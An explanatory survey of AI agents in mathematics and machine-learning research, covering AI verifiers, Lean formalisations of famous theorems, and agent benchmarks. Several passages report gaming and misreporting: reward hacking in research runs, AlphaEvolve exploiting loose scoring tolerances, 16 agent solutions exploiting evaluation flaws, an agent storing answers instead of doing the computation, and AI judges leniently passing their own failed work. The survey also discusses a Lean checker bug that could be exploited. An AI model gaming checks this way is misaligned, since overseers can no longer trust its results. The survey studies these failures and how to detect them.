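A second model is the most flexible verifier, because it can read a whole run and detect problems that no test covers. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, found a language-model judge highly effective in clear cases, while extra hidden tests added little. A model can also find faults in its own work. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, an agent built tests for other agents, and the same model reviewed those tests. The review found that files of supposedly neutral evidence gave away the answers, and that a source listed as a book chapter was a saved copy of a university home page.

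Long runs are much harder to review. Li and colleagues collected 169 research runs that contained reward hacking, most of it inserted so that they would know where it was. The typical run had over a million characters and 264 commands, one of which was part of the hack. Reviewers had to flag the commands that were part of the hack. The best reviewer, Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of flagged commands that were part of the hack with the share of the hack's commands that were flagged. Every run contained a hack, so the result doesn't show how often these reviewers would wrongly flag commands in a run without one.

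AI reviewers also tend to judge their own work too leniently. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. When the work had actually failed, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. The bias varied, and on the test of simple instructions it was statistically clear for only two of 12 judges.

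Some of this apparent bias may come from ignorance rather than favouritism. A model fails on problems it finds hard, and it would probably misjudge anyone's answers to them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats a wrong answer to the same question from an equally capable model. Pombal and colleagues report that a bias remains after they control for difficulty. Whatever the cause, a model that reviews its own work is least reliable on the problems it got wrong.

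A verifier should be independent of the system it judges. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its results wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors. Then 1% of all results are wrong and accepted. If the reviewer shares the misunderstanding behind half of the errors, it never catches those, and the figure rises to 5.5% even if it still catches 90% of the rest. Adding ten more copies of the same reviewer lowers the figure only to 5%, while adding one reviewer without the misunderstanding could lower it below 1%.

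Truly independent checks are hard to arrange with language models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that assess descriptions of images, also found signs of favouritism between models of the same family. Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and the bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the models' names. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

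In Épi, a scoring program isolated from the agent decided which results counted. Before each investigation, Huang and colleagues checked that the program reproduced the best earlier result and tested how it handled invalid input. A second model gave only advice, which could change what the agent tried next but not whether a result passed.

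## What has the cycle achieved in mathematics and algorithms, where a computer can check the answer?

Between July and November 2026, AI systems disproved the Jacobian conjecture, settled the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They also translated the proofs of two famous theorems into Lean, so that a computer could check every step. People chose all of these problems, but their help after that varied a lot.

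### New proofs and formalised proofs

A new proof settles an open question, whereas formalising a proof means rewriting a known argument in a language such as Lean. The two are easy to confuse because both can end in millions of lines of code. Formalising is difficult because human proofs skip steps that seem obvious and rely on centuries of published results, most of which nobody has put into Lean.

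| Result | Kind of work | Who chose the problem | Where the statement came from | Where the route came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4×4 matrices, 2025 | New algorithm | Google DeepMind staff | A scoring program that staff wrote | AlphaEvolve, starting from a standard search program |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | Formalisation | An Anthropic researcher | People wrote the one-line goal, and agents wrote the intermediate statements | The published proof, with details by the agents |
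| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | New proof | OpenAI staff | The official prize problem | Agents, whom staff redirected during the run |
| Finite simple groups, October 2026 | Formalisation | The company Axiom Math | The published theorem | The published proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem again, November 2026 | Formalisation | Anthropic staff | Staff supplied 60 statements | Staff supplied the milestones, and agents filled in the rest |
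| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | New proof | The mathematician Levent Alpöge | A definition already in Lean's main library | Alpöge and Claude together |

### AlphaEvolve breeds programs from the best so far

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). FunSearch had a language model repeatedly rewrite a short function, and kept the versions that scored well. One function built cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three values per coordinate, chosen so that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points. The previous best was 496.

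Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced the successor in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. At each step it puts a parent program and a few other good ones in a prompt and asks a Gemini model to edit the parent, so a new version can combine ideas from several old ones. It then runs and scores the edited program and adds it to the database. The database also keeps separate populations, so that one early high-scoring program doesn't take over the search.

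The best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 matrices, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

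Such a method multiplies 48 pairs of weighted sums and then combines the products:

$$C = \sum_{r=1}^{48} w_r\,(u_r \cdot A)(v_r \cdot B).$$

Here $u_r \cdot A$ is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of $A$, $v_r \cdot B$ is the same for $B$, and $w_r$ sets how much of each product goes into each entry of the answer $C$. That makes 2,304 weights to find. They have to satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

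DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve changed that program rather than choosing the weights directly. Its changes included how the program picks starting values and how it pushes the weights towards whole or half numbers, so that the final answer is exact. Each program's score combined the smallest number of multiplications it reached with how often it got there from different random starts. Without the second part, the search would have had no way to measure progress between one record and the next. The successful program resulted from 15 changes.

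The saving grows with the size of the matrix because larger matrices are split more times. A 4,096×4,096 matrix is split six times, and $(48/49)^6 \approx 0.88$, so the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications. But the method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so it saves nothing on matrices of ordinary numbers. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) published a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers.

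On more than 50 mathematical problems in the original study, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Later in 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, reported its results on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most and improved several, but it also exploited loopholes in the scoring, such as loose numerical tolerances. These are good results for a general tool, but people picked problems where partial success earns a partial score, which most open problems in mathematics don't offer.

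### One counterexample, and proofs written in words

A counterexample can be easy to check even when the search for it had no score to follow. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\; y).$$

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it scales area or volume near each point. For the map $(x,y) \mapsto (x + y^2, y)$, it is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, $(x,y) \mapsto (x - y^2, y)$, reverses it. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. A counterexample must be a polynomial map that has a constant non-zero determinant and sends two different points to the same place, and both properties can be checked with algebra.

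During the World Cup final in July 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the conjecture. The mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians then verified the result independently.

A proof in ordinary language takes far more work to check. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with ten questions from their own unpublished research, and kept the answers encrypted while AI systems worked on the questions. Google DeepMind's Aletheia uses language models to write, criticise and revise proofs. It solved six of the ten questions according to most of the experts who read its answers, though the experts disagreed about one of the six.

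Aletheia did much worse on problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues report that experts graded 200 of its candidate solutions and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically valid but misread the problem, often in a way that made it trivial. The other 13 correctly answered the question Erdős intended.

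Lean would have caught the 137 wrong proofs without taking any expert's time, but it might have missed the 50 misreadings, because a formal statement can contain the same mistake. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a later agent, by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, that proposes proof strategies and has Lean verify each step. It solved nine open Erdős problems.

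### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Since 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise it in Lean, with funding until 2029. In August 2026 Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, began testing how much of the work Claude could do. Anthropic announced in September that dozens of agents had finished the formalisation in 11 days.

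The argument starts by assuming that a solution exists for some prime exponent $p$ and uses it to define a curve, the Frey curve:

$$y^2 = x(x - a^p)(x + b^p).$$

A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that a certain set of symmetries attached to this curve can't be broken into simpler pieces. Wiles's argument shows that the curve must correspond to a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. Kenneth Ribet's theorem then turns this form into one of a particularly simple type, but no form of that type exists, so there can be no solution.

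Claude's first attempts failed. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. The project succeeded once the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha at Columbia University.

Prove2Me stores each statement on its own card. An agent that can't prove a statement directly can split it into smaller statements, prove that they imply the original, and leave them for other agents to prove. The platform records these links in a graph, so any agent can look up which unproved statements are ready for work. Lean checks each proof using only the statements it depends on, not their proofs, so agents can work on different levels of the argument at the same time. Each card has a plain-language description, which helps agents find results they can reuse.

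The danger in working this way is that an agent will try to prove a false statement, which holds up everything that depends on it. Lean rejects bad proofs but can't detect that a statement is false, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's day-by-day account of the run, includes an example from the last morning. One reviewer had approved a lemma by arguing that a particular case worked. A second agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had spent time on a proof.

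The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's part of the argument would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had expected to take "weeks" took just over two hours, mostly because one agent had already proved the hard part in another form.

The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes commented on priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon. But the agents had a lot of human mathematics to follow. They took their route from Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's simplified account of Wiles's proof. They took the opening step from the Imperial College plan and adapted 106 files from that project and one other. They also built on Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics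 in Lean.

When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one of the agents told the team that this was not yet a formal proof. Each card followed from the cards below it, but nobody had checked them all together. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built everything as a single project. A comparison tool then confirmed that the final statement was Fermat's Last Theorem, and a separately written proof checker, nanoda, accepted every part.

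The result is certainly correct, but it isn't a very good library. It has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and the agents produced about 6 billion output tokens to write it. They proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases they needed. In an assessment that Anthropic published with the proof, Claude also reported that about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one made elsewhere, and that an update to Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files. Buzzard was more positive, telling Anthropic that such machine-written formalisations are now robust enough for others to build on.

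Smaller projects may not need a company's resources. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

In November Anthropic repeated the Fermat formalisation without Prove2Me or directions from a researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours. They used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

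Anthropic gave the team:

- 60 statements to prove, namely the theorem itself and 59 milestones, each with a one-line description
- the definitions that those statements use
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
- 47 proved lemmas from the first formalisation

One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The instructions told the lead to divide the work and the helpers to expect assignments, but otherwise left the team to organise itself. The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, with encouragement to continue.

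Each agent had its own sandbox with no internet access. The agents coordinated through a SQL database, where they claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work. An agent submitted each proof to a shared Git repository, where a grading program checked it. The separate sandboxes solved a problem Anthropic had when it tried running 100 agents on one large machine. More than half of those runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

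The second run shows that a strong model can manage with general-purpose tools, but it is much weaker evidence that formalising Fermat's Last Theorem has become nine times faster. In the first run, the agents had to work out which intermediate statements to prove and how to define the objects in them. The second run started with many of those decisions already made, and it also used a newer model and many more agents. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have to give the older model the same 60 statements, or give the newer model only the final theorem.

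### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite groups describe symmetry mathematically, and finite simple groups are their building blocks. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. Its proof, the work of many mathematicians, runs to about 15,000 pages. Experts announced that it was complete in the early 1980s, but one substantial gap stayed open until 2004.

In October 2026 Axiom Math announced a version of the proof that a computer can check, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. These errors are arguably the most informative part of the result, because few people seriously doubted the theorem, but nobody could have read all 15,000 pages with the care that Lean requires. In the Fermat run, by contrast, the agents had written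 the false statements themselves.

### How 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, with velocity $u$, pressure $p$, viscosity $\nu$ and an outside force $f$, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0.$$

One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each problem. The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Versions A and B are that the flow always stays smooth when there is no outside force, while C and D are that it can break down, with a smooth force allowed.

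OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, proved C and D. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI staff assigned groups of agents to all the open ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others the opposite.

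The staff also set some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours by showing that a flow can break down without any outside force. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents from the other prize problems, and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. It also switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through.

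The agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once. Work on this problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many as the first Fermat formalisation used. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean and verify it.

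The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up until its velocity becomes infinite at a finite time. It is easy to construct a force that does this by choosing a velocity that blows up, putting it into the equations, and setting $f$ to whatever balances the two sides. But that force would normally blow up too, and the problem requires a smooth one. The agents had to find a flow in which the other terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that what remains is smooth.

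People chose the problem, divided up its versions, picked the stepping stone and decided where to put the computing power, while the agents found the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's description of them as autonomous agents under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians seems about right.

### The dispute over credit, and a stronger result

The idea of breaking the equations with a smooth force predates OpenAI's announcement. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed an approach that works through the force term. About a year before the announcement, Scientific American reports, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach with Alpöge, using language models to explore the possibilities. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, an important step towards the full problem.

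Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI tackled Navier–Stokes after learning of the method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American. Simon Willison, a programmer who summarised the dispute, notes that the pair had used both OpenAI's Codex and Claude extensively. This raised the question of whether their unpublished work could have reached OpenAI's model.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data. It acknowledges that the pair proved the forced Euler result first, and points out that its own proofs differ significantly. In its announcement, OpenAI said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Live Science (September 2026) reports a firmer position, that Buckmaster's prompts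 from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

OpenAI says a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge prompted the whole effort, so the timing was not a coincidence. That doesn't show that the method came from them. OpenAI had assigned agents to all four versions of the problem, two of which explicitly allow a force. Outsiders can't settle the training data question without access to OpenAI's records.

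On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a proof that the fluid can break down with no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes this as stronger than OpenAI's result. A zero force is a smooth force, so their theorem covers the forced case too. The proof also cannot rely on choosing $f$, so the terms describing the fluid's own motion have to balance exactly. This proof was also heavily AI-assisted, and a computer can check one version of it.

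### Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge made another announcement the same day. He and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for $s$ greater than 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part exactly ½. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the usual estimate, and the hypothesis keeps that error about as small as it could possibly be.

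Claude had already made progress on a related question. In August, Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased Claude research model to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it improved a partial result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic checked the argument, and Claude also produced a version for formal verification.

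The full proof in November was a collaboration in which Alpöge chose the problem and much of the direction, and Claude contributed a great deal of the detail. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

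It is hard to say how far Claude would have got with someone other than Alpöge. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) observes that Alpöge has been better than perhaps anyone at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage doesn't know how much of this is due to skill and how much to better models and more computing, but suspects some of both. A direct test would be to give several other number theorists the same model and budget, and problems of similar difficulty.

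Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper, so mathematicians could be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true well before they understood why. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge expects that most of it will prove unnecessary.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

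The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof one day after its release. The volunteers first had to be sure that the formal statement was right. Alpöge had used a definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts had examined carefully. It says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

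The definition excludes $s = 1$ because the zeta function has no ordinary value there, although Lean has to assign it one.

Dozens of people then compiled the library on their own machines and got the same exported proof. Somebody could still have hidden a different theorem under the right name, so the community wrote the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools compared that statement with the one Alpöge had proved and found an exact match.

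The last step was to run the exported proof through several proof checkers. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, used Claude Code to run many of these checks, but the verdicts came from the checkers, which are ordinary programs. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a checker called nanoda accepted the 62-gigabyte file in 28 minutes. A newer checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. Two older checkers that came with a recent version of Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one type of definition in the proof.

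There was good reason to use more than one checker, because in September the security company Trail of Bits had found a bug that made Lean appear to accept a very short false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) states that the bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's library. A successful compilation would therefore have been weaker evidence on its own. Different programmers wrote the other checkers, some in different programming languages, so those checkers are unlikely to share the bug.

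Con-leche goes further: it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. Its creator, Joachim Breitner, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people had begun to worry that an agent might find it easier to exploit a bug in Lean than to write a difficult proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. In the Riemann case, the volunteers also guarded against hidden code by running the checkers on an exported file that contained only data, so nothing in Alpöge's library could interfere with the checkers.

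## How well do agents do machine-learning research by running their own experiments?

Machine-learning experiments suit agents almost as well as proofs in Lean do, although machine learning has no equivalent of Lean's proof checker. The experiments are computer programs, so an agent can write, run and undo them without help. Many finish within minutes, and most produce a number that shows whether a change helped. Agents have become good at improving these numbers, but their results vary a lot between runs, and they seldom invent new methods.

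Low-cost experiments are usually small, but some ideas help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times as much computing. An agent that saw only the small run could easily dismiss the idea.

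Karpathy's autoresearch dealt with half of this problem. Its agent picked 20 changes based on five-minute runs, and Karpathy then tested them on a larger model. That test could expose changes that help only small models, but the agent had already discarded any that help only large ones.

### A tree of hypotheses

Karpathy's agent works through one change after another. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Arbor that arranges its ideas in a tree, with broad directions near the root and specific changes at the tips. Each entry holds a hypothesis, a link to the code that implements it, the result, and a short lesson.

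A coordinating agent reads the tree, adds a few hypotheses under one direction and chooses which to test. It hands each one to a separate agent, which makes the change in its own copy of the code, runs the experiment and reports back. That agent may fix bugs, but it may not switch to another idea if the score is poor, because the result would no longer test the original hypothesis. The coordinator records the result, updates the lessons on every entry between that hypothesis and the root, and abandons directions that the evidence has ruled out.

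In one run, the task was to improve a search agent's harness on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. The coordinator first guessed that the search agent chose answers that fitted the obvious clues but missed the finer ones. Stricter checking of answers raised the score, which supported the guess. But checking can't help if the search never finds the right answer, so the coordinator next tried to find more candidates. The final harness runs several independent searches and picks the answer whose evidence covers the most parts of the question.

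Jin and colleagues compared Arbor with two ordinary coding agents on six tasks, with 48 hours for each run. One task used the autoresearch code. The table gives scores on held-out tests:

| Task | Start | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Arbor, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps to reach a fixed loss (lower is better) | 3,325 | 3,325 | 3,287.5 | 3,237.5 |
| Final loss on the autoresearch code (lower is better) | 1.098 | 1.083 | 1.033 | 1.028 |
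| Command-line tasks passed | 69.8% | 73.6% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| BrowseComp accuracy | 45.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 67.7% |
| Quality of generated search questions | 5.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| Quality of generated maths problems | 1.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 20.8 |

(The last two rows reward questions that a strong model tends to miss at first but solves within four attempts.)

Claude Code is the fairer comparison, because it used the same model as Arbor. On the autoresearch code, it achieved over 90% of Arbor's improvement without a tree. Arbor tried 150 changes there, of which 15 beat the starting program and nine ended up in the final version. Arbor's coordinator eventually concluded that adjusting one setting at a time had stopped helping and that a bigger change was needed, but it could not use the tree to work out which one.

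Arbor also used the held-out test during the search. In each cycle, it ran its best new version on the test and kept it only if it beat the current one. The final score was therefore selected through up to 20 comparisons and is probably a little too high. If 20 versions were equally good, the best of their scores on 300 BrowseComp questions would be about 5 points too high on average, so luck is unlikely to explain Arbor's 14-point lead over Claude Code. The command-line result is much weaker, with Arbor passing 41 of the 53 test tasks, against 39 for Codex and 38 for Claude Code.

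Without further changes, the BrowseComp harness also raised accuracy on tests that were not used in the search. Accuracy rose from 25.5% to 31.5% on HLE, a set of very hard questions, and from 61% to 69% on another search test, though the second gain is only slightly larger than the error margins.

The researchers tested which parts of Arbor mattered by running versions of it on 22 past contests from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The full system would have won medals in 18 of them. A version that kept its experiments in a flat list instead of a tree would have won medals in 14, and one that kept the tree but didn't pass lessons up towards the root would have won them in 12. The lessons seem to matter at least as much as the tree, although a difference of two contests is too small to rank them.

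### Going back to an earlier workspace

*ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes a system that saves the whole workspace whenever an experiment produces a result, including code, processed data, trained models, notes and scores. An agent can then restore a network that took five hours to train, which it couldn't do from a written lesson that the approach had worked.

When the context window is nearly full, or when the agent writes a message without calling a tool, ScienceFlow makes the agent choose a starting point, either the current workspace or any saved one. The agent also decides whether to continue the same approach from there or try a new approach. A separate controller manages the machines. It can delay a job, give it a time limit or stop it if it seems unlikely to produce anything before the deadline.

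The task in one contest was to write a program that could tell icebergs from ships in radar images. The agent trained several neural networks, then got stuck. It went back to an earlier workspace and trained a model based on decision trees, using features that the networks had already computed. After another dead end, it returned to a later saved point. Over the 24-hour run, its validation loss fell from 0.110 to 0.060.

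Huawei's team tested ScienceFlow on all 75 Kaggle contests in MLE-bench, including the 22 that Jin and colleagues used. It reached medal standard in 70.2% of the 75, averaged over three runs, compared with 65.3% for the best earlier system. The lead came entirely from the contests of medium difficulty. ScienceFlow tied with several other systems on the easiest contests and was slightly behind on the hardest.

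The comparison uses published figures from systems with different models and hardware, so it can't isolate the effect of saved workspaces. ScienceFlow could use two graphics processors, and its developers estimate that it would have reached 63.6% with one. The contests are also old and public, so the winners' explanations may have been in a model's training data. That would make a medal less impressive for an agent than for the original competitors.

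Tests that removed one part at a time give better evidence. On the 22 easier contests, the medal rate fell from 80.3% to 66.7% when agents could not choose a new starting point, and to 69.7% without the controller. The team also replayed seven of the agent's decisions from one contest, trying all four combinations of starting point and direction three times each. The agent's original choice had or tied for the best average result in five of the seven cases, compared with about two expected from picking at random. In one of the two misses, the agent continued its current work near the end of the day when it should have returned to a strong earlier version.

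### Seven models, 36 tasks and 756 runs

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at how agents reach their results. They ran seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, at an inference cost of about $100,000. Most of the researchers work at Meituan, which makes one of the models, LongCat-2.0.

Fifteen tasks involved speeding up computer systems, ten were puzzles and challenges, seven involved developing models, and four required fast code for graphics processors. Each began with a correct but deliberately poor program and lasted between 2 and 12 hours. A program then scored the result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting program and an expert's solution. All models used Claude Code as their harness in the main comparison.

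Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739, and the weakest model averaged 0.237 less. When Li and colleagues counted only the best of each model's three runs, the gap between top and bottom shrank to 0.122. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but not in every run.

Repeated runs are attractive for anyone with a reliable scoring program. Opus 4.7 cost about $90 per run, before any discount for cached text, and GPT-5.5 cost about $16.50. Three GPT-5.5 runs therefore cost around $50, and the best of the three scored 0.772 on average, higher than a typical single Opus run.

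To study how the agents worked, the researchers computed three measures from the recorded scores and error messages, without using a language model as a judge. "Solution framing" is high if the agent reaches a good score early. "Execution" is high if its changes run and give correct output. "Feedback control" is high if the agent keeps its best result and recovers quickly after a change makes things worse.

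| Model | Average score | Solution framing | Execution | Feedback control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.478 | 0.888 | 0.928 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have similar values in the first two columns but worked very differently. Gemini had 84% of its eventual best score after the first recorded attempt and made only two or three attempts per run. GPT-5.5 started lower, made about ten attempts and improved steadily, with more setbacks. Gemini scored high on feedback control mostly because it rarely had setbacks, and it recovered badly from those it did have. Solution framing is also not fully independent of the final result, because the same scores determine both.

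The difficulties depended on the kind of task. On graphics-processor tasks, agents struggled to find a good approach and make it work, but they rarely lost a gain. In model development, nearly every change ran properly, but agents often failed to keep their gains.

Changing the harness made little difference to the best results. Li and colleagues ran Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Claude Code, in each model's own harness, and in an open-source harness. No model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035, and the models' ranking stayed the same. Average scores changed more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi, so a suitable harness mainly prevents bad runs.

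In a smaller experiment, Opus 4.8 rewrote LongCat's harness after observing the agent work on three tasks. The new harness included instructions to find out what the scoring program actually rewards, protect the best result so far, and attempt a larger change when progress stalls. On one task, this led the agent to switch from Python to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Scores rose by an average of 0.12 on the three tasks and 0.06 on similar ones, but there was no clear gain on other kinds of task.

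### Three new ideas in 252 solutions

Li and colleagues also asked whether the agents had invented anything. They took the best of three solutions for each model and task, 252 in all, and had Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories using the code changes and the agent's journal. People then reviewed every solution that Opus labelled as a new approach and kept the label only if the main idea clearly went beyond established methods.

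Three solutions survived. One was Kimi's program for predicting the next frame of a video, which estimated how things were moving, shifted the previous frame accordingly and corrected the remaining errors. These techniques were all familiar, but the combination did not follow from the standard approaches to that task. The other two solutions came from GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0, so the highest-scoring models produced none of the three.

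The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Another 16 exploited a flaw in the evaluation, half of them from GPT-5.5. Agents that departed from standard methods were thus about five times as likely to have found a loophole as a new idea. Similarly, in one of the study's experiments on learning across tasks, Gemini drew the wrong lesson from an earlier task and stored the answers during the warm-up instead of speeding up the calculation.

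This is why Li and colleagues call current agents engineering optimisers rather than fully autonomous researchers. The description fits the evidence, though the count of three may be too low. Nobody reviewed the solutions that Opus had classified as ordinary, so any new ideas among them were not counted. The scoring also gave agents no reason to prefer a new method to a known one that worked, and there is no human comparison. Most engineers with a working day to speed up a program would also use known techniques, and it would be useful to know how many of 252 human solutions would pass the same review.

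### The AI Scientist and its papers

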